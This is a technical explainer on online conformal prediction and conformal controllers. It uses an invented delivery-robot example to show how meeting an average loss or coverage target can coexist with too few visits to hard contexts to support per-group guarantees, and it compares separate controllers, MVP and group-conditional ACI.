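# When a sequential decision-maker avoids hard contexts: too few visits to support per-group coverage guarantees

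## Coverage guarantees, groups and self-adjusting controllers

Some automated systems act, observe how badly the action turned out, and slightly adjust how cautious they are before acting again. Such a system can keep its average error near a chosen target for as long as it runs, while almost never entering the situations in which it fails most. There is then almost no data to support a guarantee about those situations.

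The theory comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that provides error guarantees for the output of any predictive model. The example throughout is a delivery robot. Each round is one stretch of its route, and the context is its sensor readings at the start of that stretch. Most stretches are clear pavement, and some are crowded road crossings. The robot and its figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

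### Prediction sets, coverage and groups

Before each stretch, the robot must predict where a nearby pedestrian will be. A single predicted point will nearly always be slightly off, so the robot predicts a region of the ground instead. This region is a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes fixed before the robot knows the real one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) builds such sets from a conformal score, a number that grows as an outcome agrees less with the model's prediction. For the robot, a natural score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most some threshold, so here it is a disc around the predicted point with the threshold as its radius. Raising the threshold makes the set larger and safer, but less useful.

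In the standard version, the threshold comes from past cases that the model was not trained on. With 99 such cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new outcome falls inside the set with probability at least 90%. This holds even for a very inaccurate model, although its sets will be very large.

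Coverage is the share of rounds in which the prediction set contained the outcome, and miscoverage is the share in which it did not. The robot's coverage target is 90%. A marginal guarantee concerns the average over all rounds, regardless of context. Angelopoulos and colleagues write marginal coverage as the average of the coverage in each kind of context, weighted by how often that kind occurs. If crossings make up about 8% of the robot's rounds, coverage of 95% on clear pavement and only 34% at crossings still averages 90%.

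A group-conditional guarantee closes that gap by asking for the target within each group separately. A group is a set of contexts named in advance, and groups may overlap: "crossings" and "rounds after dark" can both be groups, although some rounds belong to both. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, define a group's coverage on a sequence of rounds as

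coverage in the group = (covered rounds in the group) ÷ (rounds in the group).

The denominator is the visit count n, and T is the total number of rounds. Whether a round belongs to a group must be known by the time the robot makes its prediction, so "crossings" can be a group but "rounds in which a pedestrian did something unexpected" cannot.

When groups do not overlap, the simplest way to get a group-conditional guarantee is to compute a separate threshold for each group from its own past scores. For a group with no past scores, the textbook sets the threshold to infinity. The prediction set then contains every possible outcome, so coverage is certain, but the set gives the robot no information about where the pedestrian will be.

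That trick also works on a larger scale. A robot that knows nothing about pedestrians could reach 90% coverage by declaring in nine rounds out of ten that the pedestrian may be anywhere and issuing the empty set in the tenth. Repeating this pattern within each group would also satisfy a group-conditional guarantee. Multivalid coverage rules it out by requiring the target coverage within each group and also within each level of the threshold used. The robot's coverage is 100% in the rounds with the "anywhere" threshold and zero in the empty-set rounds, so it misses the 90% target at both levels.

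### The conformal controller

A robot that plans around every prediction set it issues may stop for pedestrians who were never going to be in its way. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) therefore calibrate decisions directly, without constructing prediction sets. Their conformal controller is a rule that raises or lowers a system's caution after each observed loss to keep the average loss near a target.

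The controller needs a family of decisions indexed by a single number, the control variable λ. In their theorem a larger λ means a bolder decision, and the same convention applies here (their robot experiment reverses it). For the delivery robot, a high λ means driving fast and taking the direct route, while a low λ means driving slowly and avoiding crossings where possible. After each round the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1. In this example, the loss is 1 if the robot came dangerously close to a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, so its average loss is its failure rate.

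The update is: new value = old value + step size × (target loss − observed loss). With ε for the target, η for the step size and ℓₜ for the loss in round t,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

The robot has a target loss of 0.05 and a step size of 0.05. A failure lowers its dial by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and a clean round raises it by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Nineteen clean rounds undo one failure, so the dial stays roughly level only if about one round in twenty fails.

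The rule works only if turning down the dial, λ, eventually lowers the loss. Lekeufack and colleagues call a decision family "eventually safe" if there are a safe value s and a number of rounds K such that whenever λ stays at or below s for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is no more than some low level. The theorem requires that level to be at or below the target. (Their printed definition refers to the first K rounds, but the proof applies the condition to any K consecutive rounds.) Allowing K to exceed 1 lets the condition cover a vehicle that cannot brake or swerve within a single time step. Earlier proofs for controllers of this type needed K = 1.

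This requirement is harder to meet in some systems than in others. Prediction sets always have a safe value, because the set can include every outcome. For decisions, the existence of a safe value is a claim about the physical world that needs justification. The delivery robot has K = 1 and a loss of either 0 or 1, so it must never fail at or below its safe value, because a single failure would make the one-round average loss 1. Even standing still may not meet this requirement. In the pedestrian simulations of Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot running a rival method sometimes had to stop, and pedestrians then occasionally ran into it.

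Given an eventually safe family and a starting value λ₁ no lower than s − η, the theorem bounds the average loss over the first t rounds, for every t from K onwards:

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − s)/η + K) / t.

The proof is short. Add up the updates from round 1 to round t. Each intermediate value of the dial appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, and what remains is

λₜ₊₁ = λ₁ + η(tε − total loss).

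Solving for the loss and dividing by t gives

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁) / (ηt).

This is an exact equality. The average loss exceeds the target only to the extent that the dial is now below its starting value, so the theorem follows once the dial has a lower bound.

When K = 1, a dial above s moves by less than η in a round, so it cannot drop below s − η in that round. Once the dial is at or below s, the loss is at most the target, so the next update raises the dial or leaves it unchanged. It therefore never falls below s − η. For larger K, suppose the dial drops below s − Kη for the first time in some round. Since it moves by less than η per round, it must have been below s throughout the K preceding rounds. The average loss over those rounds was then at or below the target, so the dial cannot have ended them lower than it started. It must therefore have been below s − Kη already K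 rounds earlier, which is a contradiction. So the dial never falls below s − Kη, and substituting s − Kη for λₜ₊₁ in the equality gives the bound.

The argument holds for any sequence of contexts. It requires no probability distribution and no similarity between rounds, and it still holds if the environment reacts to the robot. This generality is the method's appeal, but it also means that the bound cannot depend on which contexts the robot met.

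For the delivery robot, T = 100,000, the dial starts 1 above its safe value, and K = 1. The bound is

0.05 + (1/0.05 + 1)/100,000 = 0.05 + 21/100,000 = 0.05021.

This figure is the robot's certificate. It permits at most 5,021 failures in 100,000 rounds. The excess of 21 failures is the same for any number of rounds, so the bound is loose early in the run. Through round 22 it exceeds 1 and is vacuous, since no failure rate can be above 1. It falls to 0.26 after 100 rounds and 0.071 after 1,000. A larger K would loosen the bound only slightly over a run of this length. With K = 40, the certificate would be 0.0506.

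### Two runs that meet the same certificate

In one possible run of the 100,000 rounds, the visiting run, the robot enters 8,163 crowded crossings and fails at half of them, while on clear pavement it fails in 1% of rounds. In another, the avoiding run, it enters only 10 crossings, because its cautious options include detours, and it drives faster on clear pavement, where it fails in about 5% of rounds.

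| | Visiting run | Avoiding run |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings entered | 8,163 | 10 |
| Failures at crossings | about 4,082 | anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| Clear-pavement rounds | 91,837 | 99,990 |
| Failures on clear pavement | about 918 | about 5,000 |
| Average loss over all rounds | 0.0500 | 0.0500 to 0.0501 |
| Certified maximum | 0.05021 | 0.05021 |

Both runs meet the certificate, and by the equality in the proof, the dial ends close to its starting value in both. It ends almost exactly there in the visiting run and at most 0.5 lower in the avoiding run, with the full 0.5 drop occurring only if all ten crossings go wrong.

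The avoiding column gives a range because the certificate holds whether the robot failed at none of its ten crossings or at all of them. Ten rounds can move an average over 100,000 by at most 0.0001. The certificate permits 5,021 failures without restricting where they fall, so the robot could fail on every visit to any group with fewer visits than that and still satisfy it. In the visiting run, the robot failed at half of its crossings, but this appears in the separate tally for crossings, so the two robots look equally safe to someone who reads only the overall figure.

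### Averages that happened and rounds still to come

"The robot fails 5% of the time" can describe a realised average, meaning that about 5% of the rounds that happened were failures, or a next-round failure rate, meaning that the robot has a 5% probability of failing if it sets out on another round of a given kind. The controller's theorem establishes the realised average. Lekeufack and colleagues explicitly describe their guarantee as one on "realized average loss", with the average "controlled in hindsight". Confusion tends to arise later, when somebody reads the figure as a forecast.

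Their own robot experiment shows that a controller can meet its target on average while the robot still hits someone. They had a simulated robot cross a crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos of pedestrians. The controller adjusted how heavily the robot's planner weighed distance from people, aiming to keep the average distance to the nearest person at two metres or more. With a step size of 50, the average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but the robot collided with a person. With a step size of 1,000, it reached its goal without a collision and averaged 3.6 metres, yet it was within 1.81 metres of the nearest person for a tenth of the time. The experiment used only one video, so these distances are weak evidence about other scenes, but they are consistent with the theorem.

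The hedging robot's prediction set is "anywhere" in nine rounds out of ten and empty in the tenth, so its long-run coverage is exactly 90%. But its chance of covering the outcome is 100% in the nine rounds and 0% in the tenth, which puts it off target by 10 and 90 percentage points respectively, an average error of 18 points. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove that such procedures exist for any tolerated error rate up to one half. They describe the difference as "gap of average versus average of gaps". A small average gap keeps long-run coverage close to its target, but the converse does not hold.

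Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, show that an ordinary design behaves like this too. They study the conformal controller's update rule in its prediction-set form, where the threshold rises after a miss and falls after a hit. If the delivery robot runs this rule on scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, again with a step size of 0.05, their bound puts its realised coverage within 0.021 percentage points of 90% after 100,000 rounds, for any sequence of outcomes. But with a constant step size, the coverage probability for the coming round equals 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often, even if every round is an independent draw from the same distribution and the score function stays fixed. The threshold keeps swinging past the right value, and the errors in the two directions cancel in the average.

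The remedy in the same paper is to shrink the step size over time. This works when the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the data are independent draws from one distribution, with a continuous score and a unique correct threshold. The threshold then converges to the correct value, and next-round coverage converges to 90%. The long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary sequences, but it tightens at a rate slightly slower than 1/√T instead of at 1/T.

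Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when realised coverage must stay very close to its target. They consider algorithms that must keep realised coverage within a constant times 1/T^β of the target on every possible sequence, and study the sum of the next-round errors over T rounds when the data are independent draws from one distribution. If β is at most one half, the smallest achievable sum grows like √T, the same rate as without the constraint. Above one half, it grows like T^β. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, where the sum grows in proportion to T and the error per round need not shrink. The result assumes that coverage may be neither too far above nor too far below the target, so it applies to the robot's prediction sets but not to its loss certificate, which is only an upper limit.

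All these next-round results assume a link between the future and the past. Without one, no useful guarantee is possible for the next round alone, because an arbitrary sequence can always turn out differently from what came before. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) dismisses the usual "one step" guarantee as impossible in the online setting for this reason, and aims for coverage on average over time instead. The independence assumption is also strong for a robot that picks its own route, since its earlier losses influence which contexts it meets.

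Even where the assumption holds, the conclusion applies only to a round drawn from the same mix as before. In the avoiding run, 99.99% of that mix is clear pavement, so a next-round failure rate of 5% would be compatible with any failure rate at crossings, just as the realised average was. To claim that the robot will fail at no more than 5% of the crossings it enters next, one needs a reason to think they will resemble the crossings it has already entered, and enough of those past crossings to estimate a failure rate. The visiting run has 8,163 past crossings and the avoiding run has ten.

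## How avoiding hard contexts cuts off their data

The avoiding run does not require a rule against crossings. Ordinary reactions to failure can produce it.

Suppose one in five stretches of the delivery robot's shortest routes goes over a crowded crossing. At first the robot enters every crossing and fails at half of them, while on clear pavement it fails in 1% of rounds. Its average loss is then 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108, about twice the target, and the dial falls by 0.0029 per round on average. Lowering the dial makes detours more attractive, so the robot enters fewer crossings and its average loss falls, as intended. But it also records fewer outcomes from crossings. If its pedestrian model is inaccurate there, or its route planner's estimate of the danger is too high, the robot stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

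### How large a hard share the target allows

Like marginal coverage, average loss is a weighted average over groups, provided that they do not overlap and together contain every round:

average loss = Σ (visit share of group) × (average loss in group).

Overlapping groups have to be split first, for example into crossings by day and crossings after dark. If p is the share of crossings, the robot meets its target when

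0.50p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05, which gives p ≤ 0.04/0.49 ≈ 0.082.

A robot that starts with p = 0.2 can reach the target in two ways. It can get better at crossing, until it fails at 21% of crossings instead of 50%, or it can take detours until crossings make up only 8.2% of its rounds. The controller receives only the loss in each round, so it cannot tell which has happened. But the robot needs practice at crossings to improve, and each detour removes a chance to practise.

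The permitted share shrinks quickly if the robot also becomes less careful on clear pavement:

| Failure rate on clear pavement | Largest share of crossings that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2% |
| 3% | 4.3% |
| 4% | 2.2% |
| 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0% |

The limit also shrinks as the hard group's failure rate rises. If the robot failed at every crossing, the limit in the first row would be 4.0%. A fixed loss target therefore allows the fewest visits to the groups with the highest failure rates.

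### When extra boldness leads back to crossings

The controller also raises the robot's dial when failures are rare. While the robot stays on clear pavement and fails in 1% of rounds, the dial rises by 0.002 per round on average, or by 1 every 500 rounds. In some designs, this eventually sends the robot back to the crossings.

Suppose the planner enters a crossing whenever the dial is above a certain level, and the failure rate on clear pavement stays at 1% whatever the dial. Rounds without failures raise the dial past that level, and the robot then enters a crossing, where it fails half the time. On average, each crossing lowers the dial by 0.0225 and each pavement round raises it by 0.002, so the two balance at about eleven pavement rounds per crossing. The controller therefore keeps collecting data on crossings, which make up the same 8.2% of rounds as before. The visiting run can come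 about this way.

The robot does not return if the dial does not affect where it goes. For example, the planner might choose routes from its own estimate of the danger at crossings, while the dial sets only the speed. If the robot can drive faster on clear pavement without failing more often, the dial keeps rising, by about 200 over 100,000 rounds, and the average loss stays at 0.01. This does not violate the guarantee, because the controller's theorem sets only an upper limit on the loss.

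A second possibility, the avoiding run, is that the robot takes its extra risk on easy ground. As the dial rises, the robot drives faster, and its failure rate on clear pavement climbs from 1% to 5%. The average loss then reaches the target, so the dial stops rising, even if a slightly higher value would have sent the robot back to the crossings.

A cap on the dial can have the same effect. If the planner enters crossings only when the dial is above 2 and the software caps it at 1.5, the planner will never enter one, however many clean rounds it completes. The cap does not weaken the certificate, because it can only make the system more cautious than the plain update would. Lekeufack and colleagues used such a limit in a simulated factory test, where the control variable was the speed of a conveyor belt and was kept between 0 and 1. The cap was harmless there because a speed of about 0.25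 already produced the target rate of failed grasps.

Whether the controller restores the missing visits depends on how the designer connected the dial to the choice of contexts, which the theorem does not specify.

In the pedestrian experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues, a planner that gave distance from people a heavy fixed weight got the robot stuck far from the crowd, so it never reached its goal. The robot never came closer than 2.27 metres to anyone and spent 95% of its time more than 3.8 metres from the nearest person. A second planner, with that weight set to zero, reached the goal in 8.6 seconds but passed within 0.16 metres of someone, which counted as a collision. The controller with a step size of 1,000 reached the goal in 16.2 seconds and spent half its time within 3.3 metres of someone.

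The cautious robot's record contains no close encounters, so nobody could use it to estimate how that robot performs in one. But the experiment did not measure a shortage of data for any group. The researchers defined no groups, and the robot saw the true positions of the pedestrians in its view whether or not it went near them.

### The hot stove effect

So far the robot has had good reason to avoid crossings, since it fails at half of them. But avoidance can also begin with bad luck. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect. People and organisations tend to repeat what has worked, so they drop an option that does badly at first and never find out that it was better than it looked. If an option does unusually well at first, they try it again, and further experience corrects the impression. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which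 sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*).

Sampling an option less after poor results can bias a learner's estimate of it, even if the learner never avoids it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner samples an option twice, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. After a first average of +1, the expected overall average is 1/6, close to the true mean. After a first average of −1, it is −2/3, because one more payoff is too little to offset the first two. Across many such learners, the mean estimate is −0.141 and about 59% of the estimates are negative, even though each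 learner simply averages the payoffs it saw.

Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any payoff distribution, provided that a better first impression always leads to more later samples. If learners update by Bayes' rule, their errors cancel out across learners, but with normally distributed payoffs and priors, most learners' estimates still end up below the prior mean. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so it matters most for a group with few visits.

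Suppose the delivery robot's planner tries ten crossings and gives up on them for good if seven or more fail. With a true failure rate of 50%, this happens to about 17% of robots. Their recorded failure rate averages 74% and stays there because they never cross again. The other 83% keep crossing, and their estimates settle at 50%. Averaged over all the robots, the final estimate is 54%.

After a failure at a crossing, rounds without failure on any kind of ground restore the controller's dial, but only more crossings can change the planner's estimate for crossings. The dial may therefore recover fully while the estimate still dates from the robot's first ten attempts.

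How easily a learner gets trapped depends on its settings. In the reinforcement-learning model in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, the effect appears when recent outcomes dominate the estimate, or when the learner nearly always takes the option that currently looks best. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias but also keeps the learner longer with options that really are poor. That would be a serious drawback for a robot that fails at half its crossings.

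Missing feedback explains only part of people's reluctance to return to an option. In an experiment from *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants chose repeatedly while one option became better or worse over time. Those who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time when the changing option improved and 67% when it got worse. Among those who also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%, so the extra information roughly halved the gap.

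### Three ways for data to go missing

A detour is the clearest case, because the robot never enters the context. The visit count for crossings does not increase, and anyone who checks it will notice.

The robot may instead reach the crossing and abstain, stopping at the kerb and calling an operator to carry it across. The visit count goes up by one, but nobody learns whether the robot would have crossed safely. The visit may still provide data on the robot's predictions if people would behave the same way with a robot on the road, because the robot can watch where a pedestrian goes while it waits and check whether its prediction set contained that position.

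In the third case, which is the easiest to overlook, the robot handles the crossing with an especially safe action, such as waiting until the road is empty. The round counts as a visit with zero loss. Two hundred such rounds would give crossings an excellent safety record, but they would provide no data on how the robot fares when it drives into a crowd at normal speed. These visits support a guarantee for the robot as it behaved, including the waiting, but not for its usual way of crossing.

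### Learning from abstentions and partial outcomes

Much of the recent work on partial feedback borrows from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The learner's regret is how much worse it did in total than the best single option would have done. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies this framework to language models that either answer a question or reply "I don't know". The user marks an answer right or wrong without supplying the correct one. If the model abstains, it receives the same signal whatever answer it withheld. An adversary may choose the questions and adapt them to the model's earlier behaviour.

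Each round, the system picks a threshold and answers if its confidence score reaches it. The outcome also gives information about other thresholds. If the system answers, every threshold at or below the score would have led to the same answer and the same mark. If it abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain, but the system can't learn whether a lower threshold would have let through a correct answer.

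Lee and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the number of wrong answers beyond the target share grows no faster than about √T, with no assumption about how the questions arise. Dividing this bound by the number of questions answered limits how far the error rate can exceed the target, so the guarantee weakens as the system abstains more. With 30,000 rounds and 1,000 thresholds, as in their experiments, the theorem guarantees at 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 7.5 percentage points above the target if the system answers every question, 14 points if it answers half and 70 points if it answers a tenth.

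Their learner does have an incentive to answer, because its loss function penalizes abstention. With their settings, the loss is about 1 for a wrong answer, about the target error rate for an abstention, and 0 for a correct answer. Abstaining therefore has a lower expected loss whenever the chance of a wrong answer is clearly above the target, as it normally is in a hard group. In one of their simulations, an adversary began by asking only difficult questions. The learner responded by abstaining often, and its error rate fell because abstentions do not count as errors. The adversary then had to mix in easy questions to keep the learner answering.

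Lee and colleagues also mixed an easier question set, TriviaQA, with a harder one, Natural Questions, and set a target error rate of 10%. When the harder set made up a fifth of the stream, the overall error rate was between 7.0% and 8.4%, depending on the model and the order of the questions. The error rate was roughly 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on the easier ones. Because the overall rate weights each set by its share of the stream, the system met its target when most of the questions were easy. They point out that their guarantee applies only to the stream as a whole.

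A different gap in the data arises under semi-bandit feedback, where the system sees the true outcome only if its prediction set contained it. For example, someone using a document search can pick out the right document if it is on the list, and otherwise can only report that it is missing. The robot would get this kind of feedback if its camera tracked pedestrians only inside the predicted disc.

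*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) describes a feedback loop that this can set off, which makes the system less cautious than it should be. A system that discards its misses keeps only the cases it predicted well, so it sets its next threshold too tightly and misses more. If the robot set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the previous batch's recorded scores and discarded the misses, its coverage would fall from 90% to 81%, then to 73%, and to 59% by the fifth batch.

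Their algorithm avoids this by starting with a set that contains every outcome and tightening it only as far as a confidence bound allows. It records each miss as a score at the current threshold and never loosens the threshold. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T the sets are never smaller than the ideal ones. The total loss from oversized sets grows roughly as √T.

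*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of a single distribution and lets an adversary choose the data. Its learner picks from a fixed list of thresholds. When the prediction set contains the outcome, the learner can compute how every threshold would have done. After a miss, it can infer only that all stricter thresholds would have missed too. In 50,000 rounds on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the learner's miscoverage approached the 15% target even when the scoring function changed during the run. Its prediction sets were larger than those of a method given every label.

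Yang and colleagues bound the excess miscoverage by the regret per round plus a remainder. As they define it, part of that remainder equals the miscoverage rate minus the target, which is the excess itself. So the inequality alone does not show that the excess disappears. For that they rely on experiments in which the relevant factor shrank as T grew.

Each of the two semi-bandit methods learns a threshold from the whole stream without distinguishing between groups, so a group that the system rarely visits has little influence on that threshold.

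### How visit counts grow with time

Two designs that send the robot to fewer crossings can produce very different amounts of data over a long run. The table assumes that every visit is informative.

| Growth of the visit count | A design that produces it | Visits in 100,000 rounds | Visits in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to T | The dial controls entry and balances at 8.2% | 8,163 | 81,633 |
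| As √T | The robot enters a crossing in a share 1/√T of the planned rounds | 316 | 1,000 |
| As log T | The robot tries a crossing each time the number of rounds has doubled | 17 | 20 |
| Not at all | The planner gives up after ten crossings | 10 | 10 |

Visits to crossings also grow in proportion to T when the robot can't avoid them, for example because every route to a customer includes one. Square-root growth is typical of methods with built-in random exploration. The learner of Yang and colleagues picks a threshold at random at a rate proportional to 1/√T. With the settings of their ImageNet experiment, each of the 200 thresholds gets about 38 random tries in 50,000 rounds, and would get about 121 in 500,000. These counts include tries everywhere the robot goes, so few of them happen at crossings if the robot rarely goes there.

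*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gets labels only by requesting them, which it does in a fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds. The number of labels therefore grows as T^(2/3), which gives about 2,150 labels across all groups in 100,000 rounds.

With square-root or logarithmic growth, the number of crossings rises without limit while their share falls towards zero. The average loss depends on that share, but the accuracy of the estimated failure rate at crossings depends on their number. A robot's average loss can therefore hold steady at 5% whether the robot is still learning about crossings or stopped learning about them long ago.

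The number of visits so far may not show whether a robot is still retrying or has given up. After 100,000 rounds, the robot that keeps retrying has 17 visits and the one that gave up has ten. The timing of the visits shows the difference more clearly. The first robot last entered a crossing in round 65,536, while the second may have entered its last one within the first hundred rounds.

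## How online per-group guarantees depend on visit counts

The most direct way to get a guarantee for crossings is to give them their own controller. The controller's theorem then applies to the crossings alone.

### A separate controller for each group

Suppose the delivery robot has one dial for crossings and another for clear pavement, and updates each only after a round of its own kind. The proof adds up a dial's updates and never uses what happened between them, so the visit count n simply replaces T:

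average loss at crossings ≤ 0.05 + 21/n.

The guarantee still allows 21 failures above the target, but now over n rounds instead of 100,000. The bound on the failure rate is 0.053 after 8,163 crossings but 2.15 after the avoiding run's ten crossings. Because a failure rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous until n reaches 23.

The same holds for prediction sets. With a separate threshold for crossings, scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, realised coverage over n crossings is within 21/n of the 90% target. Coverage can never miss that target by more than 0.9, so the bound excludes nothing until n reaches 24. Only crossings whose outcome the robot observes count towards n, because it cannot update the threshold without one.

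A separate dial for crossings would have ruled out the visiting run, in which the robot failed at half of its 8,163 crossings. But a separate dial requires a setting at which the robot crosses without ever failing. A shared dial can have a safe setting simply because low settings lead the robot to take detours. Detours can't make crossing rounds safe, because a stretch that the robot avoids doesn't count as a crossing round.

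The crossing dial also cannot recover while the robot avoids crossings, because it moves only after a crossing. A shared dial would still rise after clean rounds on pavement. Suppose the planner switches to detours once the crossing dial is 0.5 below its starting value. A robot that fails at half its crossings lowers the dial by 0.0225 per crossing on average, so it stops crossing after about 22 crossings. That is about how many the bound would have needed to become informative, and the dial stays fixed for the rest of the run.

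Overlapping groups cause a different problem. If "crossings" and "rounds after dark" each have a threshold, a crossing after dark has two. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, reject separate controllers for this reason. The larger threshold will probably cover too often, and issuing both prediction sets complicates the decision that follows. Splitting the groups until none overlap leaves fewer visits in each piece, and k groups can produce up to 2^k pieces. Twenty groups could produce more than a million, about ten for every round in the robot's run.

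### Why correct coverage can be uninformative

Even a group-conditional guarantee that holds exactly may be of little use. The hedging robot from earlier, which outputs a mix of "anywhere" and empty sets, can have exactly 90% coverage after ten crossings without using any data about pedestrians. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this strategy "cheating". The strategy's coverage error shrinks like one over the number of rounds, as fast as the separate controller's bound.

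An ordinary method can come close to this strategy unintentionally. Bastani and colleagues tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the prediction-set form of the controller, on 20 years of stock returns. They sorted the examples by score instead of by date, so a threshold taken from past scores would never have covered the next outcome. ACI kept its marginal coverage by issuing the trivial set, which contains every outcome, on most days.

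### MVP and its rate of 1/√n

Multivalid coverage rules such strategies out, because it must also hold at each level of the threshold. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm for achieving it, MVP (short for MultiValid Prediction), divides the thresholds between 0 and 1 into m equal buckets. For each pair of a group and a bucket it tracks how many rounds fell into both, and the surplus of covered rounds over 90% of that number. A negative surplus means too little coverage. Each round then goes as follows:

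1. MVP looks up which groups contain the current context.
2. For each bucket, it combines the surpluses of those groups into one score. It first divides each surplus by roughly the square root of its count, and an exponential function gives large imbalances extra weight.
3. If every bucket has a positive score, it uses the threshold 0. If every bucket has a negative score, it uses 1.
4. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring buckets with opposite signs and picks at random between two thresholds just either side of their shared boundary. It sets the probabilities so that the two scores cancel on average.

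The two candidate thresholds are so close together that they almost always cover the same outcomes. An adversary can therefore do very little to worsen the imbalances by choosing the outcome. This holds only if the scores do not concentrate on a single value, which adding a little random noise can ensure.

For every pair of a group and a bucket, the theorem bounds the expected distance between realised coverage and the target by

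c × √((n + 1) log^(1+ε)(n + 2)) / n,

where n is the number of rounds in that pair, ε is any positive constant, and c depends on ε and on the numbers of groups and buckets. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. An earlier algorithm by Gupta and colleagues had a rate of about √T/n, which is much worse for a rare group. In 100,000 rounds, 316 visits give √T/n = 1 but 1/√n = 0.056. With 8,163 visits the figures are 0.039 and 0.011.

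These comparisons leave out the constants, which are large enough to matter. With two groups and ten buckets, the most favourable ε gives a bound of about 1.6 for 8,163 visits, even if all fall into one bucket. The bound becomes informative only after more than 30,000 visits to a single bucket. Bastani and colleagues believe that their proof overstates the effect of the numbers of groups and buckets. A simpler version of the algorithm has a smaller constant but brings back the √T/n rate.

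Bastani and colleagues point out that no method can improve on 1/√n for threshold-calibrated coverage, because realised coverage varies by chance. Even if the robot knew the exact distribution of pedestrian movements and every set had exactly a 90% chance of covering the outcome, its realised coverage over n crossings would have a standard deviation of 0.3/√n. That is 9.5 percentage points for ten crossings, 3 points for 100 and 0.33 points for 8,163.

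The separate controller's 21/n drops below this level once n exceeds 4,900. The controller can do better than chance variation would allow because, after too many misses, it issues larger sets until the average is right again. Threshold calibration rules out this kind of correction, since extra hits at a high threshold cannot make up for misses at a lower one.

### Group-conditional ACI

Ramalingam and colleagues give up threshold calibration and aim only for the right coverage in each group, where groups may overlap. Their group-conditional ACI keeps one number θ for each group, starting at zero. The threshold for a round is the sum of the numbers for all groups containing its context, which lets groups share evidence. Each of those numbers rises by 0.9 times the step size η after a miss and falls by 0.1 times η after a hit.

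As in the proof for the controller, adding up a group's updates gives an exact result:

distance between the group's coverage and 90% = |θ| / (ηn).

The guarantee for a group therefore depends on how large its number can become. Ramalingam and colleagues show that the sum of the squares of all the numbers grows by at most a fixed amount per round, so no single number can exceed a multiple of √T. For k groups and a tolerated miscoverage α below one half, the distance is then at most

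√(T × (k(1 − α)² + 2(1 − α)/η)) / n.

With T = 100,000, two groups, α = 0.1 and a step size of η = 0.05, the bound is about 1,940/n. It is vacuous below 2,156 crossings and falls to 0.24 at 8,163 crossings. A step size of 1, which Ramalingam and colleagues used when comparing methods, reduces the bound to 585/n.

In the running example, the bound is far too pessimistic. Crossings and clear pavement do not overlap, so each round involves only one number and group-conditional ACI behaves exactly like two separate controllers. Neither number can then exceed 1.045, so the true guarantee is 20.9/n. The bound is more than 90 times larger because its analysis must also handle overlapping groups, whose numbers could in principle move far apart in opposite directions while their sum stays between 0 and 1.

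How far they really drift is unknown. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that √T is the right order for groups with partial membership, where a round can belong to a group with a weight between 0 and 1. Their example has one group, every score is 1, and the membership weight in round t shrinks like 1/(2√t). The threshold never reaches 1, so the method covers none of the group's total weight, which is about √T after T rounds.

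They conjecture that for ordinary groups, which either contain a round or do not, the numbers grow much more slowly, perhaps with a limit that depends only on how many groups there are. Their experiments on stock prices, measurements of aircraft wings and US census records support this. In all three, the largest number stayed below a small constant, so the coverage error shrank like 1/n. MVP converged more slowly and had not fully converged for some of the smaller groups by the end. The census test included four very small racial groups that Bastani and colleagues had left out of theirs. Still, each group's membership was fixed in advance, so these results cannot show what happens when a learner's own failures make a group rare.

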